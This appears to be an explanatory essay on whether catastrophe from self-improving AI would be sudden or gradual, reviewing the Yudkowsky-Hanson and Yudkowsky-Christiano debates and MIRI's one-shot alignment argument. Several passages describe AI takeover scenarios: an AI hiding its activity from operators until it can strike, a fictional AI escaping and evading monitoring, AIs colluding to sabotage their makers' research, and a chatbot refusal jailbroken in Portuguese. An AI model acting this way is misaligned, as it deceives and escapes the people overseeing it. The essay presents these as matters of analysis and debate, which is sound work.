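# Sudden or gradual catastrophe from self-improving AI: the debate and the difficulty of putting numbers on it

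## What sudden and gradual risk mean, and how AI could improve itself

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which are then more help in building the next ones. The idea goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. This was a thought experiment for decades, but AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki.

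People who worry about this loop disagree about whether the danger would build up through harms that people can count and correct, or arrive abruptly once AI passes some threshold. Much of the argument depends on how people define "sudden" and "explosion", which both have several meanings.

### Cliff edges

Nuclear engineers call the abrupt kind of danger a "cliff edge effect". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines it in its *Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary* (2022) as severely abnormal conditions that result from "an abrupt transition from one status of a facility to another" after a small change in a parameter or input. For example, if floodwater is ten centimetres below the top of a plant's flood wall, a further rise of twenty centimetres can send it over the wall and into the backup generators. *Evaluation of Design Robustness of Nuclear Installations Against External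 Hazards* (2024), a summary from the engineering firm SGH, lists the need for margins wide enough to avoid such effects among the lessons of the Fukushima Daiichi accident.

Applied to AI, a cliff-edge risk is one where a small further change in conditions causes a very large jump in harm. Gradual harm grows in steps small enough for people to observe each one and respond before the next. A threshold is the value of some quantity at which a system's behaviour, or the harm it causes, changes in kind. These terms don't describe the total amount of harm, since gradual harm can become enormous and some sudden jumps are comparatively small. The analogy with nuclear plants is weaker than it looks, because a plant's engineers usually know which parameter to watch and can build in a margin, while there is no agreed parameter for AI.

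A smooth trend can lead to a sudden failure. In an invented example, an attacker's capability starts at 50 on some scale and grows by 10 per cent a month, while the defence stays at 100. The defence stops every attack weaker than itself and none that is stronger.

| Month | Attacker | Defence | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 | none |
| 6 | 89 | 100 | none |
| 7 | 97 | 100 | none |
| 8 | 107 | 100 | large |

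The attacker's capability grows steadily, by about nine points in the seventh month and about ten in the eighth, while harm stays at zero until the eighth month and then jumps. If the defence improves by 5 per cent a month, harm still jumps, but not until the fifteenth month.

The sudden jump in harm comes from having a single wall as the defence. If we replace that wall with a hundred separate targets whose defences are spread evenly from 50 to 150, the same attacker can break 5 of them after one month, 47 after seven and 57 after eight. The attacker's capability grows along the same curve as before, but the harm now rises gradually, and the first month's harm serves as a warning. So we can infer little about harm from the claim that AI progress is smooth until we know what the defences are.

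### Four meanings of "sudden"

"Sudden" can mean a jump in capability, a jump in harm, a loss of reversibility or a lack of warning. People arguing about AI often switch between these meanings, though any one of the four can happen without the others.

A test that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, runs on each new release shows a steep rise in capability without a catastrophe. The model is given code that trains a small AI system and has to make that code run as fast as possible. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that the average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026, and that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The size of the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The rise was close to a leap, but it hurt nobody,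 and Anthropic could see it in its own tests and could have shelved the model.

The attacker example has the reverse pattern. Harm jumps while capability does not, anyone who measured both attacker and defence would have had months of notice, and the defenders might restore everything the next day. The nearest real case is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share indices plunged and rebounded in less than half an hour, temporarily wiping out almost $1 trillion in market value. Trading firms had taken years to adopt high-speed algorithms, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) classifies the crash as *gradual* loss of control because of that slow spread. Someone looking at that afternoon's prices would surely have called it sudden. Both labels are right, because the first describes how the algorithms spread and the second describes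 how prices moved.

A change can become hard to reverse without any dramatic event. Chan and colleagues point out that as people do less of the research, they may lose the expertise they need to find and fix problems in AI systems. If a laboratory let its last such experts go on a date it had announced a year earlier, it could not easily go back, even if its models were no better the next day, nothing had broken and everybody had known the change was coming.

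Chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals once common in refrigerators and air conditioners, are mainly an example of harm without warning. In Chin's account, households used them for years with no sign that they were doing harm, until researchers proposed in 1974 that the chemicals might destroy stratospheric ozone. The damage was slow, and governments still had time to agree on a phase-out in 1987.

Fears of an AI takeover usually combine several of these kinds of suddenness. Chin compares such a takeover to the Chilean coup of 11 September 1973. Six months earlier, President Salvador Allende's party had raised its share of the vote to 44 per cent. The military then overthrew the government after covert preparation, and the dictatorship lasted 17 years. The harm came abruptly, with little warning and no quick way back, but it did not require a sudden jump in the army's capability, the kind of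 suddenness that gets most of the attention in debates about AI.

### How the loop works

Building a leading AI model takes engineering, such as writing code and overseeing the training, and it takes research: choosing experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next. AI can take over parts of both. In plain steps, the loop runs like this:

1. An AI system writes the code for some change, perhaps to the way a model learns from its data.
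2. It proposes experiments to test the change, or takes them from a researcher, and runs them on the company's computers.
3. People or AI systems judge the results and keep what helped.
4. The company builds those improvements into the next model.
5. The new model takes over the earlier jobs and does them better, faster or more cheaply.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that self-improvement does not require a single program to rewrite itself. The loop can pass through AI agents, human staff, automated tests and computing infrastructure, provided that the improvements from one round add to the capacity for the next. A change that improves one component may not meet this condition, because it does not necessarily make the whole system better at research.

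People still do some of the steps. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, humans chose the question and wrote the scoring rules, then Claude agents designed and ran every experiment. The question, which is still open in AI safety, was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic thinks people are better, for now, at choosing which problems matter and which results to trust.

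Chan and colleagues describe the same loop in terms of labour, with better AI amounting to a larger and faster research staff that then builds better AI. They estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at roughly today's running costs, a single leading company's computers could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

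How quickly AI can improve itself depends on what is being improved. Better algorithms can be put to use in the next round of improvement almost immediately, whereas better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction. Much of the literature therefore concentrates on a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms accelerate progress on a fixed stock of hardware. Software improvements can also be slow, since a large training run can take three months or more. The philosopher Toby Ord calls the time each round takes the "generation time", and argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that modellers have neglected it.

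### From assistance to explosion

Writers use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. Ord applies it to everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains soon taper off, and in this sense it is already happening. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor, which has not happened yet. The broad usage seems more convenient, as long as narrower terms specify how far the process has gone.

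*AI assistance* means that people direct the research while AI does parts of it, as at the leading companies in 2026. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, cites an OpenAI employee who said the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running experiments that humans direct. By Anthropic's own figures, the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026.

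*Full automation* means that AI does all the work of improving AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define a slightly different milestone, automatability, which is reached when AI on its own can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost. A company could reach that point and still employ people because of regulation or slowness to change.

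*Self-sustaining acceleration* means that AI progress keeps speeding up without more human researchers or computing hardware. Suppose a model's capability doubles in 12 months. If the next two doublings also take 12 months each, progress is fast but steady. If they take 15 and then 19 months, progress is slowing. If they take 9 and then 7 months, it is accelerating. The outcome depends on whether the gains from better AI researchers outpace the growing difficulty of new discoveries.

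Fully automating AI research would therefore not guarantee that progress accelerates. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines, but Cunningham and colleagues find that it may not if ideas become harder to find or some necessary input runs short. Acceleration also doesn't strictly require full automation, since a fixed number of human researchers could still be part of the loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) places the onset of acceleration at a stability boundary of the whole research system, and explicitly not at any particular level of intelligence.

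*Intelligence explosion* is the most loosely used term. Chan and colleagues define it as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a process in which each system builds a better one, faster than the last time, resulting in exponential growth. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the phrase for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, and they don't count exponential growth as even an acceleration.

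The infinity comes from adding up the doubling times. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each one after it takes three quarters as long as the one before (9 months, 6.75 months and so on), the endless series adds up to 48 months, when the model predicts unlimited capability. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this will literally happen. A real process would hit some limit first. He also identifies a kind of growth that is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity. It could count as an explosion under Chan and colleagues' definition, but not under Cunningham and colleagues' stricter one. The looser definition is more useful for assessing danger, because people could lose control of AI long before its capability became infinite.

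Popular accounts tend to merge two thresholds, one for the speed of progress and one for harm. The economist Noah Smith describes the familiar picture, in which AI becomes "godlike nearly instantaneously" on reaching a certain capability, and Smith (2026) asks in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* whether AI safety should be organised around that picture at all. The attacker in the example above crossed the harm threshold at a constant 10 per cent a month, with no acceleration. An accelerating system that stayed sealed in a laboratory could cross the speed threshold without injuring anyone.

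They do interact. Ord warns that self-improvement could make each release a larger jump in capability, which would deprive society of the chance to learn from the harm intermediate systems do. An attacker whose strength grows by 10 per cent a month stays fairly close to the strength of the defence for several months. One that doubled every month would go from half the strength of the defence to twice its strength in two months.

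Four positions dominate the debate over how the danger would arrive. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues in *The Problem* (2024) that catastrophe would come suddenly, once AI is smarter than people. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects continuous but very fast progress, with an AI takeover possible within six to twelve months, as Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh separates "decisive" from "accumulative" risk and argues that catastrophe could also build up through many smaller harms that weaken society until it can no longer recover. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, as earlier technologies did, leaving people time to adapt.

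## The case that catastrophe would come suddenly

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 founded the institute that became MIRI, developed most of the case that catastrophe would come suddenly. The original argument was that an AI able to improve itself would surpass human intelligence too quickly for anyone to respond. The case now depends more on the claim that people will get only one chance to build a safe AI that is strong enough to overpower them. Someone can accept this claim without believing that AI would improve so quickly.

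### Fizzle or runaway

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, expected that machines able to design better machines would leave people far behind. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people had to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) quotes that condition, which Yudkowsky left out when he quoted the passage in 2013.

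Good did not show how much each machine would improve on the last. If the first redesign added 10 points to a machine's capability and every later one added half as much as the one before, the total gain would never exceed 20 points.

In *Hard Takeoff*, written during a long exchange of blog posts with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that AI "takeoff" would be abrupt. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. He began by comparing two ways of using the interest on a bond. If the owner spends the interest, total earnings rise in a straight line, y = mt, where m is the rate of return and t is time. If the owner buys more bonds with it, the equation becomes dy/dt = my and the total grows exponentially. He argued that human progress had never involved full reinvestment, because evolution improved brains without being improved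 by them, and people improved their tools without redesigning their own brains. An AI that rewrote its own way of thinking, he argued, would be reinvesting everything.

Yudkowsky thought AI self-improvement should either peter out, because each improvement contributes too little to the next, or run away, which he called going "FOOM". For AI to advance at a pace people could follow, its returns would have to diminish at almost exactly the right rate. He thought this was unlikely and compared it to passing through a keyhole.

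One reader correctly objected that the bond equation has no keyhole, since it gives smooth exponential growth whatever the value of m. The keyhole appears only if the returns change as the AI improves. Suppose that an AI's capability doubles in a year, and that each later doubling takes a fixed multiple of the time the previous one took. Ten doublings would make it about a thousand times as capable.

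| Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|
| half as long | 2 years |
| a quarter shorter | 4 years |
| a tenth shorter | 6.5 years |
| the same | 10 years |
| a tenth longer | 16 years |
| half as long again | 113 years |
| twice as long | 1,023 years |

These figures partly support Yudkowsky, since fairly modest differences in returns make the difference between a transition of a few years and one of a century. But the range is wider than "keyhole" suggests, because anything from a tenth shorter to a tenth longer gives a transition of roughly six to sixteen years. Whether AI falls in that range depends on the actual returns to research, which he did not estimate.

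Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI was unlikely to progress on a human timescale, because human timescales are a small part of what is physically possible. A two-gigahertz processor gets through about 10^15 steps in a week and 10^19 in a century. Yudkowsky calls that whole range a narrow window in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which collects his and Hanson's posts. This would be a good argument if an AI's speed of improvement could fall anywhere on the scale, but one reader of his post *Hard Takeoff* gave a reason to doubt that. People would do all the early work, and the AI would then rely on the human economy for parts, so progress would start on a human timescale. Large training runs take months, which also suggests a start on a human timescale.

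Yudkowsky also expected jumps from other causes. Humans share about 95 per cent of their DNA with chimpanzees, which "lightly" suggested to him that a few final changes can turn a middling mind into a far more capable one. An AI that was improving slowly on a thousand processors might take over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rent more, and then run every later improvement on ten thousand times as much hardware. He expected another leap when AI could do AI theory as well as researchers, well enough to rewrite a standard textbook. He doubted that any mathematics could predict the course of a takeoff with so many possible jumps and bottlenecks, so he kept to the qualitative claim.

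By 2013 Yudkowsky was treating the size of the returns as an open problem. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) illustrates the problem with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. It would die out if k was below 1 and grow if k was above 1. Fermi's team brought k to 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, until they shut the reactor down. They had time to do this only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged late, from the decay of fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. An increase in k of less than one per cent would have been enough to cause a disaster.

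Fermi had calculated beforehand that the reactor would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody understands thinking well enough to do the equivalent sum for AI, and he offers the reactor as an illustration, not as evidence. He describes three possible outcomes:

- *Fizzle* (k below 1): each further gain takes exponentially more work, so that millions of copies of a genius like John von Neumann achieve little more than one.
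- *Combustion* (k just above 1): AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, and people have some chance to react. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson.
- *Explosion* (k well above 1): an AI rewrites its software or gets hold of more computers, with no need to wait for new chip factories, and is soon far beyond human ability.

Yudkowsky's main evidence for the explosion comes from evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so the returns to better brains had apparently not collapsed by the time they reached human level. That is some evidence against the fizzle, but it is weak evidence about returns above human level, or about returns to AI research, which is a different activity from natural selection. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for many decades, which is something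 like the middle case. Yudkowsky answers that people could reinvest their gains in everything except their own brains.

### Hanson's case for many small improvements

Hanson thought Yudkowsky had the wrong picture of how improvement happens. He imagined a firm called UberTool that plans to keep using its tools to improve its tools until it can take over the world, and he asked what would persuade anyone to invest in it. Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. His team built computer tools in the 1960s partly to build better ones, and in 1968 they showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools take thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones accumulate across a large community of makers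 and users.

Hanson also distrusted the mathematics. Dozens of factors drive growth, and many of them speed each other up, yet the usual result is still exponential growth with rare jumps. It is easy to get an explosion from a model with two such factors and no diminishing returns. He also expected rivals to copy one another. Farming and industry had left much smaller gaps between winners and losers than some earlier transitions, mainly, he thought, because information had started to leak more easily. An AI project whose advances leaked in the same way would struggle to get far ahead of its rivals.

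Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop had left out the most important component, the brains that did the inventing. Better software helped the team work, but their brains stayed the same, whereas an AI able to redesign itself would have no such fixed part. He also denied that a crowd could substitute for a better mind, since four chimpanzees are not equivalent to one human. Hanson replied that being able to change your own design doesn't mean you know what to change, just as you can tell that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to make a car.

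Late in the exchange, Hanson estimated that Yudkowsky's scenario required an AI's capability to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. Yudkowsky said this was not his view. He expected the AI to take some years to reach a critical point, and then to improve between a hundredfold and a millionfold before it had advanced nanotechnology. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his earlier definition of "fast" as "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", but he now wrote that a two-year FOOM would still support his argument. This was a large concession, because someone who expects smooth but very rapid progress could also accept a two-year takeoff.

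Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky foresaw how AI would be built. Hanson thought it would start with uploaded human brains. Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, considers that less likely now that machine learning has advanced so much faster than brain uploading. Yudkowsky was for years highly sceptical of neural networks, the basis of today's systems. AI research in 2026 resembles Hanson's picture because thousands of people at competing companies do it. It also increasingly meets Yudkowsky's condition, because AI now does part of the inventing.

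The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* identifies a gap in the 2008 argument that remains even if Yudkowsky was right about the returns. If an AI that exceeds people at everything would improve itself explosively, slightly weaker AIs would presumably have sped up research already, each by somewhat less than its successor, so progress could accelerate steadily up to that point. A jump requires the further premise that self-improvement fizzles below some level of ability and takes off above it. Nuclear weapons had a threshold of this kind, while guns started as a poor rival to the crossbow and improved gradually. Good's argument doesn't establish which of the two cases AI resembles.

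### A single critical attempt

In its current position statement, MIRI treats Good's loop as only one of several reasons to think that AI won't stay near human level for long. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. Connecting ten times as many chips can give an AI ten times the computing power, whereas the width of the birth canal held back the growth of the human brain. The Go example is less impressive than it sounds, because Go's fixed rules and clear winner let a program practise against itself indefinitely, and research has no equivalent.

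MIRI expects a superintelligence, meaning an AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity, to pursue goals of its own. It expects those goals to be wrong because developers do not know how to instil the right ones reliably. MIRI argues that if anyone builds such a system with methods like today's, the expected outcome is human extinction. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, makes the same case to a general audience and emphasizes that humanity would have only one attempt to get it right.

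The book argues that humanity "only gets one shot at the real test" of alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. While an AI is too weak to overpower humanity, people can survive a failure of alignment, study it and try again, but the failure is permanent once the AI is strong enough to prevent anyone from retraining it or switching it off. Developers therefore have to work out their methods on weaker systems, and those methods must then work the first time they are used on a system that developers cannot correct.

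The book gives examples of safeguards that worked in one setting and failed in another. In late 2022 companies trained chatbots, in English, to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes. In 2024 users were still getting around such training by asking in Portuguese. Companies could fix such failures because they were still in control afterwards. The worry is that going from a weak AI to a dominant one would change conditions much more than going from English to Portuguese, particularly since a weak AI might behave well only until it could win.

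Max Harms, who works at MIRI, compares the situation to an asteroid spotted so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. Everything engineers have learned from earlier spacecraft would help, but they couldn't try again. The comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks practice creates a second chance, though it doesn't show that the attempt would fail. Whether it would fail depends on how closely the practice resembles the real thing, the point the book's reviewers challenged most.

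### Does the argument depend on a jump?

Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued that the book's case depends on a sudden jump in AI capability. She reasoned that if AI improves continuously, even fairly fast, the systems just below the dangerous level will be similar to the ones just above it, and people can learn from the weaker systems' failures. The claim that humanity has only one shot at aligning superintelligence therefore assumes a radical break between present AI and superintelligence. Collier complained that the book states this assumption in two sentences of its introduction and never defends it. She added that AI has spent plenty of time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, a gap Yudkowsky once expected it to cross almost at once. Yudkowsky responded to an earlier version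 of the review that he did not believe his arguments depended on a fast takeoff.

Harms (2025), in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, set out that response at length. Sable, the AI in the book's fictional scenario, cannot improve itself much until after humanity has lost control. Harms says this was deliberate, to show that the book's argument does not need an intelligence explosion. On this view, current safety research is relevant but insufficient. A decade of smooth progress would help, but the problem is so hard that people would probably still fail on the attempt that counted. They would learn something from a weaker AI's failed takeover, but they would still have no experience of an AI strong enough to succeed.

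In the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier agreed that "FOOM" had been the wrong word, but maintained that the book needs some radical discontinuity to support its claim that everyone *will* die, not just that everyone might. In the book's story, an AI called Sable thinks for sixteen hours one night and comes up with a plan to escape that works. Another commenter replied that earlier AI models had already had thoughts of that kind, and that Sable depends on three technical advances, about as many as separate one real generation of models from the next. Somebody else pointed out that Sable also develops a new way of thinking that its makers' monitoring cannot follow. The sudden event in the story is therefore the failure of the monitoring, which a fairly ordinary improvement in capability could cause.

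Collier's other objection seems stronger. Harms defines the dangerous system as a misaligned superintelligence *capable of taking over the world*, so losing to it is final by definition. But the definition doesn't show that every AI smarter than people would be capable of taking over. Biologists told Collier that the bioengineering in scenarios like the book's would need long rounds of physical experiments, however clever the designer. There might be a wide range of ability in which AI outperforms every human expert but still could not defeat humanity alone, and what people did while AI was in that range would affect the outcome. They would still face a first attempt against an AI that could win, but with much more experience and perhaps with AI help.

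The philosopher William MacAskill, who reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* critically, puts the chance of an AI takeover between 1 and 40 per cent. His comment on *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by MIRI's Rob Bensinger, also gives his best guess that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years of progress would happen in one. He gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance to much larger explosions. MacAskill also asks how, if the only complaint about present safety work is that it is insufficient, anyone can be so confident that it will stay insufficient, even with help from near-human AI and time gained by controlling or bargaining with misaligned systems.

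Bensinger argues in his post that it is hard to be more than 90 per cent confident in every assumption that would make racing to superintelligence safe, which leaves at least a 10 per cent chance of ruin. MacAskill replied that a 10 per cent chance was neither what Yudkowsky and Soares claim in their book nor what he had disputed. He is right, and the exchange shows how much of the disagreement is about certainty. The argument that people get only one attempt is a good reason to think catastrophe could come without an earlier failure they could recover from. To show that extinction is nearly certain, Yudkowsky and Soares must also show that nothing people learn beforehand will be enough to prevent it, and their evidence for that is mostly past failures of safeguards.

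### Would an AI want a more capable successor?

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) disputes an assumption that goes back to Good, that a machine able to build a better machine would do so. He argues that a capable AI would have reason not to build a stronger one, because the stronger AI could endanger it for the same reason that AI could endanger people. For example, an AI that makes paper clips might build a stronger AI to collect steel, and the new system might then dismantle the hardware the old one runs on.

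An AI could not solve the problem by copying its own instructions into its successor. In one experiment that Salib describes, researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys, always with more chests than keys. When they later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, though half were now useless. It had learned to value the keys as well as the chests. An AI's real goals can differ from its official ones in this way. Those real goals are spread across billions of numbers that nobody can yet read, so the AI could not simply pass them on.

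Salib argues that whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and aligning its successors. He expects it to improve itself without pause if it can align its successors before it recognises the danger, and otherwise to stop, at least for a while. He thinks recognising the danger is the easiest of the three and alignment the hardest, so he predicts that progress will level off near human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

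Readers of an earlier version of Salib's paper replied that many improvements carry little risk of changing an AI's goals. The AI could run on faster chips, use better tools, or make temporary copies of itself and delete them after each task. Salib anticipates some of this in the paper, arguing that a copy that wants to make paper clips *itself* would compete with the original, and that building faster hardware might require a chip factory, which people would notice. He also responded that safer improvements would probably bring smaller gains. That may be true of any single change, but a long series of small, safe gains could still take an AI well past human level.

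An AI might also risk building a successor that did not fully share its goals. If its makers were going to delete or replace it anyway, refusing to build one would not protect those goals, and a successor that shared some of them would be better for the AI than one that shared none. If an AI did learn to align its successors, that would not reassure people, because it would align them with its own goals, and Salib himself rates those cases as highly dangerous.

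The most practical difficulty is that people currently run the self-improvement loop, with companies deciding when to train the next model. An AI's reluctance would slow the loop only if the AI could refuse the work or sabotage it. Salib thinks AIs could cooperate to resist, perhaps more easily than people can, but a group of AI systems secretly obstructing their makers' research would already be a serious loss of control.

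## The case that progress will be fast but continuous

Paul Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that AI could become far more capable than people and take control from them, but he disagrees about the years leading up to that point. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano argued that the most powerful AI would arrive in a world that slightly weaker AI had already transformed. On this view, AI's capability grows quickly but without jumps, and a weaker version of every dangerous system appears first.

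This is usually called "slow takeoff", which is misleading. Under Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, or grows by a little under 3 per cent a year. Doubling in four years would require growth of 19 per cent a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be by far the fastest growth the world economy has ever had.

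### Why weaker versions should come first

Christiano argues that a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a better one, and that a somewhat worse version of an extraordinarily capable AI would still be worth a fortune. If a company could raise the money to train an AI able to take over the world, somebody could almost certainly have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that would merely transform it, and made "absurd profits" for six months. With many companies looking for such profits, some company would pursue each small gain as soon as it was possible, leaving no large gain for one project to make all at once. Christiano accepts that nuclear weapons broke this pattern, but he finds the arguments that AI will break it much weaker.

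Yudkowsky's comparison of humans with chimpanzees, which have similar brains but have had almost none of our impact, poses a difficulty for Christiano's view. Modern humans evolved from chimp-like ancestors in seven million of the 500 million years of animal evolution. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander calculates that the same proportion of AI's history since 1955 is about one year. An AI that went from chimp level to human level in a year would not have time to double the economy before reaching human level.

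Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for science or technology, so easy improvements in those abilities could go unused for millions of years. AI companies want useful systems and would make such improvements immediately. Alexander compares evolution to a firm that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department, then sets one up and suddenly sells millions.

Yudkowsky replies that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a small change to a brain suited to chipping hand axes and outwitting rivals was enough for building nuclear plants. He concludes that such leaps are possible and that AI developers might stumble on one. He is right, but that doesn't make a leap likely. For AI to repeat the jump from chimps to humans, the systems just short of the leap would have to be nearly useless, but companies have since sold a great deal of AI that falls well short of human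 generality.

### What the doubling test measures

A smooth curve can fail Christiano's test. Suppose AI can fully substitute for human workers, so world output is the sum of what people and AI produce. The table shows total output for two growth rates of AI output, with human output held at 100.

| Year | World output if AI's output triples each year | World output if AI's output grows tenfold each year |
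|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 100 |
| 1 | 104 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 | 100 |
| 3 | 133 | 101 |
| 4 | 200 | 113 |
| 5 | 400 | 225 |

With tripling, the economy first doubles within a year between years 4 and 5. It almost doubles over the preceding four years, and ordinary growth in human output would make up the difference, so the takeoff counts as slow. With tenfold growth, the economy grows by only an eighth in four years and then doubles in one, so the takeoff counts as fast, although neither curve contains a jump. In a comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, the commenter, apparently Christiano, puts the dividing line at roughly a tripling each year and raises his chance of a fast takeoff, by this test, from 30 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent.

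A recovery from a slump can also look like a takeoff. Daniel Kokotajlo looked for historical precedents and found a near miss in the three centuries after 1300, when world output doubled following a long decline.

### The 2021 discussion

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about the essay in an online chat that September, after Yudkowsky had written a long, exasperated commentary on it. Christiano expected coding assistants to start out poor, improve gradually, and greatly speed up programming well before any catastrophe. At some point, he thought, AI would double the productivity of AI research as a whole. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. He expected annual spending on AI research and development to have grown from about $10 billion to something like trillions by then.

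He also predicted, more generally, that if some AI could improve itself explosively in a day, a system built years earlier would already have done so over a month. If he is right, the first dangerous system will be weaker and slower than the one-day system, but not harmless.

Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay at about 5 per cent a year until everybody suddenly died. He thought regulation would keep most of AI's benefits out of the economy until then. When researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and regulators take years to approve it, designing one in an hour changes very little. The company whose AI ended the world might already have the technology for a true self-driving car but still be a few years from getting it approved.

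He also thought that the weaker versions might give no warning. An AI that could hide 95 per cent of what it was doing from its operators would do nothing suspicious, because it could still be caught, while one that could hide everything would strike. The second might come only hours of progress after the first, and people would see nothing unusual until it acted.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed most sharply about competition. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, was well ahead of earlier programs. Christiano thought this happened because a large laboratory had taken up a problem that individual programmers had been working on, and that an industry spending trillions would leave no such gap. Yudkowsky replied that a field can have plenty of money while nobody funds the idea that matters. The Wright brothers built their aeroplane while most spending on transport went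 elsewhere, and the decisive AI could likewise be a strange prototype from outside the mainstream of the field. Christiano's argument therefore depends on both large total spending and investors recognising the right approach early enough for several of them to be pursuing it.

### Why they struggled to bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to find a prediction they could bet on and mostly failed. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex, OpenAI's coding model, stagnated for five years or improved massively in two. Christiano proposed betting that world output would grow by 10 per cent in some year before the catastrophe. Yudkowsky agreed that such growth would fit Christiano's view, but his own side of the bet would pay out only as the world ended. Christiano complained that anyone who claims to have foreseen what surprised other people has to say beforehand what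 to expect. This seems fair. Yudkowsky's view may be correct, but past events aren't evidence for it if the opposite outcome would have fit it too.

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually agreed on one bet, and Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* after an exchange in November 2021. He gave an 8 per cent chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent. In the summer of 2025, Google and OpenAI both announced models that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and Christiano conceded.

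Christiano had written that losing the bet might raise his chance of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent. But he had warned that they could learn little from the bet about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because theorem proving had attracted so little investment. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that the five problems AI solved were no harder than ones it could already solve. Both men had thought gold unlikely. The result is decent evidence that Christiano underestimated the speed of progress, but only weak evidence of a sudden jump.

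### Smooth on one graph, sudden in life

Yudkowsky's best reply holds even if the underlying technology improves smoothly. He argued that somebody can always find a quantity that rose smoothly, even when the things people care about change abruptly. In the comments on their debate, Matthew Barnett had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models mostly stayed on the existing trend for Penn Treebank, a test of how well a model predicts text. The writer Gwern answered that researchers could not have told from such scores at what point a model would go from a toy to something useful. Yudkowsky added that smooth trend lines might lie beneath even the end of the world, but to predict the date from them, people would need to have watched the same thing happen on a few other planets.

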